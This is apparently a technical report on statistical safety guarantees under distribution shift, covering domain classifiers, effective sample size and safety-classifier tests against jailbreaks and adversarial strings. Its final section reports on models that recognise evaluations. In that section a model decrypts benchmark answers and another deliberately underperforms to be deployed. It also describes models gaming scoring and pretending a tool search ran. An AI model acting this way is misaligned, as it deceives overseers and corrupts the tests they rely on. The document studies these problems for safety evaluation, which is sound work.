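Suppose the classifier is given the agent's list of tools and classifies all 3,000 held-out examples correctly. By the rule of three, its error rate is at most 0.1%, so TV is at least 0.998 and some density ratio is at least 500. This rules out the moderate ratios that reweighting needs. It doesn't prove that overlap is zero, since a few agent-like sessions could exist among millions of chats. The operator knows there are none only because the trial chatbot had no tools.

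### When the classifier fails

A classifier that does no better than chance may just be a poor classifier. In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) simulated inputs with 12 features and shifted two of the features by three standard deviations in 1% of the deployment inputs. A random forest trained on 10,000 examples from each distribution classified 49.9% of the held-out examples correctly (p = 0.65). They then changed the cutoff so that the forest assigned an input to deployment only if it gave deployment a probability above 0.7. With this cutoff, it assigned 75 of 10,000 deployment examples and 13 of 10,000 calibration examples to deployment (p < 0.001). The forest had learned the difference, but its random guesses on the other 99% of inputs had hidden it.

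A better classifier can't solve the problem completely. Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that, for continuous data, no method can give a useful upper limit on TV without assumptions. Any method that gives a valid 95% upper limit for all distributions must return 1, the largest possible value, at least 95% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical. This holds even with a single feature and for any sample size.

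For example, suppose someone draws two lists of a trillion conversations each from the same population, with no conversation on both lists. Calibration data come from the first list and deployment data from the second. TV is 1, but if we sample 3,000 conversations from each list, no test on those samples could distinguish them from two samples of the original population.

The problem is smaller if inputs fall into a limited number of kinds. Hore and Barber cite results showing that with K kinds, the sample needed to distinguish a TV of zero from a fixed positive value grows at least as fast as K^(2/3). The required sample is manageable for 20 topics, but there are far too many kinds of whole conversations.

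They propose adding the same random noise to both sets and bounding the TV between the blurred versions. With 3,000 examples in each set, the 95% upper limit is the distance between the blurred samples plus 0.032. But if the data vary in many independent directions, the blurred samples stay far apart unless the noise is large, so without large noise the limit is close to 1 even for identical distributions. Large noise can undermine a safety claim by erasing the difference between a harmless conversation and the same conversation with the rare phrase that triggers harm.

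### What each result permits

For the medical shift, the limit on the harm rate was the old limit plus TV. That bound comes from a short calculation. If the chance of harm h(x) for each input stays the same, the change in the harm rate is

Σ (q(x) − p(x)) h(x).

Since h(x) is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when h is 1 wherever q exceeds p and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals TV. Therefore

deployment risk ≤ calibration risk + TV.

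*Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) lists the general version, for any quantity between 0 and 1, as a well-known lemma.

To use the bound, the operator needs an upper limit on TV, but the classifier gives only a lower limit. For each classifier result, the table shows the lowest risk limit that the bound could still give, assuming a calibration risk of at most 0.1% and ignoring sampling error.

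| Balanced accuracy | TV is at least | Lowest possible risk limit | Largest density ratio is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2.1% | 1.02 |
| 66.5% | 0.33 | 33.1% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 90.1% | 10 |

If the classifier's accuracy is 95%, the operator can't get a guarantee this way. The harm rate may still be low, but the operator can no longer show that from the old data.

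A classifier accuracy of 50% doesn't let the operator claim the 0.1% in the first row, because TV could still be anything up to 1. If the operator assumes that the classifier's accuracy is within one percentage point of the best possible, TV is at most 0.02 and the risk limit is 2.1%, 21 times the original claim. Keeping the limit to 0.2% would require a TV of at most 0.001, or a best possible accuracy of at most 50.05%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, even a classifier with 50.05% accuracy would need about six million held-out conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level.

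### Kernel tests and tests on model scores

A kernel two-sample test uses a fixed formula, the kernel, to measure how similar two examples are. It compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the two samples, and it doesn't require a trained classifier.

In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, the classifier test was usually at least as powerful as kernel tests. It distinguished machine-learning papers on Bayesian inference from papers on deep learning in every trial, while the standard kernel test did so in 91% of trials and a faster version in 26%. On photographs of facial expressions, the standard kernel test did slightly better, at 100% against 99.7%.

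The classifier test wastes some information. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) compares it with the best possible test for two normal distributions that differ only in their means. The classifier test's power improves with sample size at the optimal rate, but the paper's formulas imply that it needs about 2.5 times as much data as the best test when there are many features and the difference is small. Part of the loss comes from splitting the sample. Accuracy also ignores how confident each prediction is, and *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes using the predicted probabilities instead.

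A third kind of test uses only the outputs of the deployed model, such as the probability that the chatbot's monitor assigns to "harmless". Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated many shifts in image data and found that tests on an image classifier's outputs detected them best overall. Leong ran a similar test on the scores of four safety classifiers, and it detected 86.8% of the simulated shifts. But most of the shifted data were harmful prompts and the reference data were benign, so Leong cautions that the result measures how well the test detects a change in scores, not a fall in accuracy. Without recalibration, the test's false alarm rate also rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic.

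| Test | What it compares | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Guesses about where held-out inputs came from | Differences the classifier did not learn, or that affect few inputs |
| Kernel | Average similarity within and between samples | Differences the kernel barely registers, especially with many features |
| Model scores | Distribution of the model's outputs | New inputs that get the same mix of scores as the old ones |

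None of these tests uses outcome labels, so a purely conditional shift escapes all three.

### When every shift raises an alarm

Two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution. Michel and Näf credit the statistician Jerome Friedman with the objection that, given enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the test will therefore always find a difference, however small. Such a test would be of little use to an operator as an alarm.

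In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) show how common such alarms are. They tested monitors for models that make predictions from tables of data, using seven shifts that clearly reduced accuracy and seven that did not. Their own monitor briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new data while staying correct on labelled old data. This is easier when the two datasets differ. The table shows their results averaged over each group of seven shifts.

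| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | 94% | 83% |
| Test on predicted probabilities | 88% | 53% |
| Their monitor, on the model TabICL | 95% | 43% |

On one benign shift, in census data on income, the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the kernel test still raised an alarm every time. Nguyen and colleagues' results for their monitor are somewhat optimistic, because they used known shifted data to choose one of its settings. They also prove that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. Accuracy changes only if inputs the model gets wrong become more or less common, while the monitor also reacts to changes among inputs the model gets right.

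How much this objection matters depends on what the operator uses the test for. If the operator is deciding whether to switch the system off, an alarm caused by a benign shift is a false alarm. But if the operator is relying on a statistical guarantee, the alarm is still relevant, because the calibration data no longer represent deployment and the operator needs another argument that the harm rate is acceptable.

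Some methods test for worse model performance instead of any change in distribution. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's risk has risen too far above its normal level, so a harmless change in the inputs should not trigger an alarm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to look for a drop in accuracy.

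Another reply is to run the test on a representation that keeps only information relevant to harm. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did something similar when they compared real photographs with generated ones. Every test on raw pixels separated the two almost perfectly, even when the generated images looked good, because the generator left a faint checkerboard pattern. They then ran the tests on features from a network trained on natural photographs, and the results distinguished good generators from poor ones.

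This choice, like dropping any feature, assumes that the outcome depends only on what remains. Lu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their road tests. If it is false, we can infer little about harm from a low TV between the representations. The size of the representation also matters. When Lu and colleagues changed it from 64 dimensions to 10 or 128, overall accuracy stayed at 54–56%. But the 10-dimensional version located the shift in almost entirely different kinds of driving scene, and the 128-dimensional version could not locate it at all.

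Rabanser and colleagues point out that inputs can always change in ways that leave a reduced representation unchanged. They consider this very unlikely unless someone is trying to cause it, and they do not offer their method as a defence against attackers. The operator of a public chatbot can't assume such changes are unlikely, because some users search for phrasings that get past its safeguards.

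Rabanser and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether a detected shift is harmful. The operator takes the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment, has people label them, and measures how often the system fails on them. Because these inputs are the least typical of the old data, the system's failure rate on them is not an estimate of its failure rate across all deployment inputs.

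## Effective sample size and how it misleads

Operators who turn a domain classifier's output into importance weights usually also report the effective sample size, which measures how much precision is lost because the weights are unequal. It is an unreliable check on overlap, though many people use it as one because a few huge weights make it very small. It depends only on how unequal the weights are, so it reaches its maximum when they are all the same. That result is correct when nothing has shifted, but it can also occur under full separation if clipping gives every calibration example the same minimum weight.

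### Kish's formula

The formula for n weights is

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

*Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to reweighting gravitational-wave data, traces effective sample size to Kish, who introduced it in 1965 to measure the precision lost through unequal weights. It equals n times the square of the average weight, divided by the mean squared weight. Exact density ratios average 1 over calibration inputs, so in a large sample the effective sample size is n divided by the mean squared weight. By this formula, the medical shift reduced the effective sample size of 3,000 conversations to about 2,000.

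*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by asking how many examples drawn directly from deployment would be as precise as the weighted ones. Let y be an example's label (1 for harm, 0 for none) and R the deployment harm rate. The variance of the self-normalised average is approximately

(1/n) × (average of w(x)(y − R)² over deployment).

With m labelled deployment examples, the variance would be the average of (y − R)² divided by m. If the weights are unrelated to (y − R)², the average weight over deployment factors out of the weighted estimate's variance. That average equals the mean squared weight over calibration, so the two variances are equal when m is n divided by the mean squared weight.

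The result is only approximate because the variance formula leaves out the bias of a self-normalised average, the next step leaves out any link between weights and outcomes, and the operator then has to estimate the mean squared weight from the same sample. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) completed a derivation that Kong had published only in part in 1992. They concluded that the formula relies on so many assumptions that it is hard to call it even a reasonable approximation.

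Because the formula ignores the outcome, it can overestimate or underestimate how much the sample is worth. In the medical example, the 3,000 conversations were worth only about 750 for estimating harm. If all the harm had been in the non-medical conversations, which have a weight of 0.84, the same 3,000 would have been worth about 3,560, which is above the formula's maximum of n, or 3,000.

The formula for effective sample size never gives a value below 1, so its result can be far too high when the shift is large. For the two normal distributions with 100 features, 3,000 divided by the mean squared weight is about 0.00000004. The formula overstates this value by a factor of at least 20 million for any sample.

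### Precision without accuracy

The formula is still useful for describing random error. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* that, once the weights are fixed, the variance of a weighted average of outcomes between −1 and 1 is at most 1 divided by the effective sample size. For a harm label, which is between 0 and 1, the limit is a quarter of that, so with an effective sample size of 25 the standard deviation is at most 10 percentage points. But this limit only covers the spread around the average's expected value, which will be wrong if the weights are wrong.

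*Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Malz, Ashton and Colombo, 2026) uses the effective sample size to calculate how far coverage might stray from its target by chance. Weighted conformal prediction kept coverage within that range when the covariate shifts were created by resampling simulated data. On data that simulated a later run of the detectors, weighting improved coverage, but it still fell further below the target than chance could explain, which suggested that the shift was not purely covariate.

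### Two cases with 300 examples

Suppose one of 300 calibration examples has a weight of 100 and the other 299 each have a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 129.9 and their squares to about 10,003, so the effective sample size is 129.9²/10,003, or about 1.7. This low value correctly reflects that the estimate depends mostly on the label of the first example, which has 77% of the total weight.

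Suppose all 300 weights are 0.1. The weights add up to 30 and their squares to 3, so the effective sample size is 900/3 = 300. Weights of 1 would give the same figure, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the formula's result. The weighted average equals the original average, so the weighting hasn't corrected for the shift.

An operator can get from the first case to the second by clipping more and more tightly.

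| Cap on the weights | Effective sample size | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 239 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 0.10 |

The labels are the same in every row. Clipping raises the effective sample size by discarding the information about which example matters most in deployment.

Rules based on changes in the effective sample size can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues refine their model in rounds and stop when the effective sample size stabilizes. They clip the weights, and the effective sample size would also stabilize if every weight reached the lower limit.

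### Four safety classifiers

Leong's tests of four safety classifiers, which produced the perfect separation described earlier, show this failure in detail. Two of the models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small, and the other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are large language models. Each test used 300 calibration prompts and 200 shifted prompts, with a coverage target of 90%. The shifted prompts were of three kinds:

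- jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from public collections
- harmful prompts paraphrased by GPT-4o
- harmful prompts with an added string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to fool DeBERTa.

Leong estimated the weights by logistic regression on each model's internal representations and clipped the weights to between 0.1 and 10. Each cell in the table gives the coverage lost to the shift, the coverage regained by weighting (both in percentage points), and the effective sample size.

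| Classifier | Jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Added strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 / 16.0 / 88 | 51.5 / 39.0 / 46 | 32.5 / 2.0 / 206 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0 / 2.0 / 300 | 51.5 / 0.5 / 300 | −2.0 / 0.0 / 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0 / 2.0 / 300 | 71.5 / 1.5 / 300 | 26.0 / 10.0 / 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 22.5 / 7.5 / 300 | 72.5 / 0.5 / 300 | 44.5 / 6.0 / 300 |

The perfect separation affected every model except DeBERTa and put all 300 weights at the minimum of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the effective sample size was 300, the maximum possible, but weighting did little to restore coverage. Llama Guard's coverage on paraphrases had dropped from 89% to 17.5%, and weighting raised it only to 19%.

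Even the small gains in those rows came at least partly from the fixed weight of 1 that Leong gave every new prompt, rather than from reweighting. That weight was ten times that of each calibration prompt, and it moved the threshold from the 90.3% point of the calibration scores to the 93.0% point, whatever the new prompt was. Tibshirani and colleagues' method would have used the new prompt's own weight. At the cap of 10, the new prompt's share of the total weight would have been 10/(30 + 10), or 25%, which exceeds the tolerated error of 10%. Every prediction set would then have contained both labels, and the operator would have seen that the calibration data were no help.

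DeBERTa regained the most coverage where its effective sample size was lowest. On the added strings, 92.7% of its weights were at the minimum and it regained almost no coverage. On jailbreaks, its weighted coverage reached 98.5%, well above the target. Leong did not measure the size of the prediction sets, so some of that coverage may have come from sets that contained both labels.

Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions, the repair mentioned earlier, brought coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Their effective sample sizes fell from 300 to about 20 and 85, respectively. The repair depended on the number of dimensions. ShieldGemma's weights were all equal again at 64 dimensions, and Llama Guard's were at 128.

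A control without any shift showed that separation can be an artefact. Leong randomly split one set of prompts into groups of 300 and 200 and fitted the same regression to Text-Moderation's representations. It identified the correct group for 94% of the training prompts. On held-out prompts, it ranked a random prompt from the second group above one from the first 53% of the time (an AUROC of 0.53), where guessing would give 50%. The correct weights are all equal here, so the effective sample size should have been 300, but it was 147. Reducing the dimensions raised it to as much as 277. Under a real shift, the same change had lowered it, so neither a rise nor a fall reliably indicates improvement. DeBERTa's representations passed the control with an effective sample size of about 289. Leong did not run the control on the two large models.

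The coverage figures also have a serious confound, which Leong acknowledges: all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted prompts were harmful. If a prompt's text determines its label, no shifted prompt could have appeared in the calibration data, so the two distributions had no overlap to recover. The threshold at 32 dimensions came from scores on harmless prompts, and the theory of weighted conformal prediction gives no reason to expect it to suit harmful ones. The results are therefore good evidence about how the weights collapse, but weak evidence that reducing the dimensions would restore coverage elsewhere.

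### Language models as judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found the same combination of a separating classifier and nearly equal weights. They studied language models that act as judges, estimating the probability that another model's answer is correct. These probabilities are often too high or too low, and a common remedy is to fit a correction curve to labelled examples. Afrin and Shihab fitted the curve in one domain, such as school mathematics, and applied it in another, such as writing code. Eight judges and eight domains gave 448 transfers.

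Each curve used 24 labelled questions from the old domain. To weight them, Afrin and Shihab trained a domain classifier on the words in the questions, capped the weights at their 95th percentile and rescaled them to average 1. The classifier's median AUROC was 1.0, but the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. The average Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, was 0.362 with or without weighting. In 34% of transfers, the corrected probabilities were worse than the judge's original ones.

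This could be because the relation between the judge's score and correctness changed, the domains don't overlap, or the estimated weights are wrong due to a poor model or too little data. To tell these causes apart, Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the judges' records, so that they knew the correct answer. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Change | No correction | Estimated correction | Exact correction |
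|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift designed to need weights | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Different share of correct answers | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | Unknown |

In the designed covariate shift, answers with low scores were correct more often than answers with high scores. The old domain contained mostly high scores and the new one mostly low scores. Estimated weights did as well there as exact ones, so the code works when there is overlap. The correction in the third row adjusts for the share of correct answers instead of using importance weights. On real changes of domain, it made 49% of transfers worse than no correction.

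Afrin and Shihab conclude that the real domains did not overlap in the representation they used, and they make no claim about other representations. The evidence is suggestive. They did not use cross-fitting, which would have kept the domain classifier from weighting the texts it was trained on. The classifier had only 40 training texts and many more words, so it might have separated even two random halves of a single domain. The artificial shifts also used 200 old examples instead of 24, so they do not rule out too little data as the cause.

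A few labels from the new domain helped more than weighting. In this comparison, temperature scaling adjusts the judge's confidence with one parameter, and Platt scaling fits a curve with two.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, old labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, weighted old labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, 16 new labels | −0.136 | 12% |
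| Temperature scaling, old labels | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 new labels | −0.171 | 9% |

Much of the difference between the first row and the last comes from the simpler method, which did fairly well even with old labels. New labels still improved both methods. Temperature scaling with 16 new labels was again the best when Afrin and Shihab repeated the study with answers from another model. Sixteen labels are enough to adjust a judge's confidence, but not to support a strict safety limit. Even if all 16 labels were "harmless", the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate would be 17%.

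### Other ways to check the weights

Chatterjee and Diaconis criticise the related practice of trusting an importance-weighted estimate once its estimated variance is small. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below it, however far apart the two distributions are. An operator who waits for a small variance may therefore stop sampling long before the estimate is accurate. The theorem shows this only in principle, since its bound on that sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1. They have no proof for self-normalised estimates, which are more common in practice. They expect estimates of KL divergence to have the same weakness, because those also depend on importance weighting having worked.

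They propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size if this average is below, say, 1%. In their coin-tossing example, this measure correctly showed that small samples were inadequate, while the estimated standard deviation did not. Calculating it requires inputs and weights but no labels, so an operator could use any unlabelled conversations left over from the trial.

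They also give an example in which their check fails. Suppose that a million kinds of conversation are equally common in calibration, and that one of them makes up half of deployment. That kind has a weight of about 500,000, and every other kind has a weight of about 0.5. A calibration sample of 3,000 conversations has a 99.7% chance of missing that kind. All the weights in the sample are then equal, so the largest share of the total weight is 1/3,000 and the effective sample size is 3,000, even though the sample doesn't include the kind of conversation that makes up half of deployment.

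*MDRefine* (2024), a paper on software for refining molecular simulations, compares Kish's formula with a version based on entropy. The entropy version uses a geometric average where Kish's formula uses an arithmetic one, so a single large weight affects it less. In the two cases with 300 examples, the measures give the following results.

| Measure | One weight of 100, the rest 0.1 | All weights 0.1 |
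|---|---|---|
| Kish's formula | 1.7 | 300 |
| Entropy version | 6.4 | 300 |
| 1 / (largest share of the weight) | 1.3 | 300 |
| Average weight | 0.43 | 0.1 |

In the second case, only the average weight shows a problem, because correct density ratios should average about 1. The average would also reveal the missing half of deployment in Chatterjee and Diaconis's example. But an operator who rescales the weights to average 1, as Afrin and Shihab did, can no longer use this check.

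*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights and estimates a number k, which is higher when extreme weights are more common. If k is above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance, and the paper treats the effective sample size as unreliable. For the earlier pair of normal distributions in which deployment has three times the variance, the true k is 2/3. The check is useful on raw weights but less so on clipped ones, because clipping removes the tail that k describes.

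### Reading the two diagnostics together

All these measures use only the weights of calibration examples, whereas a domain classifier also uses deployment inputs. In the example with a million kinds of conversation, a classifier could learn that one kind is common in deployment and reach a balanced accuracy of 75%, even though the effective sample size is perfect.

The classifier's accuracy also limits how large the effective sample size can be if the weights are correct. Suppose the classifier is right with probability a on inputs from either source. The inputs it assigns to deployment make up a share a of deployment and 1 − a of calibration, so their average weight is a/(1 − a). For the inputs it assigns to calibration, the average weight is (1 − a)/a. A mean square is never less than the square of the mean, so

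mean squared weight ≥ a²/(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/a.

Dividing n by the right-hand side gives the largest effective sample size that correct weights would allow in a large sample.

| Held-out accuracy | Largest effective sample size, as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 75% | 43% |
| 95% | 5.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% |

An operator who sees 95% accuracy and an effective sample size of 80% therefore knows that either the weights are inaccurate or the sample has missed the inputs with the largest weights.

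| Held-out accuracy | Effective sample size | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Nearly full | The shift is small, or the classifier has missed it |
| Near chance | Much reduced | The weights mostly reflect overfitting, as in Leong's control |
| Moderate | Reduced, and below the limit for that accuracy | Weighting may work if the ratios are accurate and there is no conditional shift |
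| Nearly perfect | Very small | There is little overlap, and a few labels determine the result |
| Nearly perfect | Full | The most dangerous pair: the weights have corrected nothing, and the "weighted" guarantee is the old one |

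## Language models that can tell a safety test from real use

Many language models can now tell test conversations from live ones by the text they read, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters more than an outside domain classifier's ability to separate calibration data from deployment data, because the model's behaviour can depend on which kind of conversation it detects. A domain classifier might rely on a date stamp that the chatbot never sees, and its success would then have no bearing on the chatbot's harm rate.

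In two cases from 2026, language models recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised that it was taking a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how the evaluation group Apollo tested Meta's model Muse Spark. In its reasoning, the model named Apollo and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning tests that tempt a model to misbehave. It also underperformed on purpose so that Meta would still deploy it.

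In the worst case, a safety test measures only how well the system recognises tests. Suppose a chatbot does harm in every conversation it classifies as real use and in none that it classifies as a test. Suppose also that it recognises 99.99% of tests and mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests, the rates OpenAI measured in an experiment described below. The harm rate is then 0.01% in testing and 94.6% in deployment, and a test of 3,000 conversations has a 74% chance of finding no harm. Nobody has reported a model this extreme. But a system that can recognise tests can produce Kaur's worst case, in which all the harm comes from inputs that are rare in the test, without any coincidence, because its own classification determines which inputs lead to harm.

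As with the agent's list of tools, the operator can't restore overlap by omitting from the analysis the cue that reveals the test, because that cue is still in the model's input and may affect its behavior.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own sessions, each in a fresh context, and asked whether they came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested for alignment, or good conduct, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

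| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

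Scheming means pursuing hidden goals, and reward hacking means gaming a task's scoring. GPT-5.2 identified nearly every scheming test when asked, but its reasoning while it worked mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of them. In the rest, it may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have done so without writing it down. The first column therefore measures what the model can detect when asked, which may be more than it notices while working.

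The first column implies that the total variation distance (TV) between scheming tests and real use is at least 0.946, by the identity between accuracy and TV. Reweighting the tests would not work. GPT-5.2 classified 94.6% of real-use transcripts as real use, but only about one of the 10,000 scheming tests. A correct importance weight for that one transcript would be about 9,500, and the effective sample size of all 10,000 would be about 1. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on a single transcript, but the tests clearly contain almost nothing that resembles real use.

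A model can detect a possible test without its output showing this, so researchers also examine its internal activations. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on these activations, to find the activity associated with test awareness. It then steers the model towards or away from that state and measures its performance on safety tasks. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, which describes the same method, reports a significant effect on safety that differed between models. Steering provides stronger evidence than probing alone because it changes the model's test awareness without changing the task.

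*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the newer model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite, internal readings showed the model considering that it might be in a test. The model also mentioned testing in its written reasoning about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed that increase mainly to more refusals and to differences in how they were worded, so the number of such remarks can change without much change in how strongly a model suspects a test.

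Filtering the training data may not remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes a small training run in which researchers had removed every example that mentioned being evaluated. The model's awareness still increased during training.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Some of the cues that reveal a test are in the task itself. Williams and colleagues inspected the detector's reasoning and found that it relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with school assignments. Evaluators can avoid most of these cues by using requests that real users have sent.

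Other cues come from the environment, and they are harder to remove when the model being tested is an agent. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files, websites and services that have since changed. Evaluators can rarely recreate these exactly. They also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

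Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' replies. They started from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only versions of network services.

The realism win rate measures how often a judge, here GPT-5.4, mistakes a simulated ending of a session for the real one. The judge sees the start of the session and both endings in random order, and has to pick the real one. A win rate of 50% means the judge is guessing. The additional sources raised the win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%.

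A low win rate proves that simulated sessions differ from real ones, but a rate near 50% doesn't prove that the two overlap. If the total variation distance between real and simulated sessions is TV, even the best possible judge errs with probability at least (1 − TV)²/2. An error rate of 11.6% therefore means that TV was at least 0.52, while a rate of 49.5% means only that it was at least 0.005, and a better judge might find a difference that this one missed. The same model served as both simulator and judge, although Williams and colleagues spent eight rounds improving the instructions for each in turn.

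Comparing behaviour is more relevant to safety than a judge's guesses. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones, "just about, within error bars".

This approach needs real sessions to copy, and the original session becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old model's. An operator whose chatbot has never had tools has no such sessions, so it would have to invent both the requests and the replies. Ivanov, who wrote a set of tests for scheming called LURE, reports that they were indistinguishable from production data. But such tests would still be samples from the evaluator's idea of what deployment looks like.

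### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation forecasts how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary chats, which the operator in the earlier examples would like to know before changing the model. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Another language model, the grader, then labels the response for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour in the new model.

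Off-policy evaluation reweights the old model's responses, and with long responses the weights become unusable. Replay avoids the weights by collecting new responses and labels. It still assumes that people will bring similar conversations to the new model. It also covers only one response at a time, so it leaves out how users would react to the new model's answers. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

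Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Their results cover only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and exclude business accounts, API traffic, Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

They made forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. They froze the forecasts before looking at the production results, so they could not adjust them to fit. However, the forecasts used a software update the team made after GPT-5.4's release, so they were not strictly pre-release predictions.

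### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), while a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI had been using for this purpose was right in 7. The comparison excludes misaligned actions because the difficult prompts do not test for them. When misaligned actions are included, the replay method correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of large changes. Because there are only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the 92% would run from 64% to almost 100%, even if the cases were independent.

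Predicting the rate itself was harder. The table shows how often the GPT-5.4 forecast was closer to the true rate than each alternative.

| Change in the true rate | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 categories | 4 of 4 |
| By less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All categories | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue (p = 0.66 in the preregistered test). The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers selected categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so assuming no change had to be wrong by at least that much. An operator doesn't know before release which categories these will be.

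OpenAI reports that the median error across all the releases was a factor of 1.5. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but any forecast that correctly separated common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones would score well on this measure.

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If the chatbot operator replayed 3,000 conversations and found no harm, the rule of three would again give an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of harm, but only for replayed conversations. If the rate in real use could be higher by the same factor of 21, the limit there would be about 2%.

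The method did better at discovering that a kind of misbehaviour exists. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. This is only one example, though, of a fairly common behaviour found in hindsight. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

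A forecast can be wrong because conversations change after release or because the replay differs from the real system. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by replaying the model on conversations from its own deployment.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own | The conversations |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations and GPT-5.4 in real use | The replay environment |

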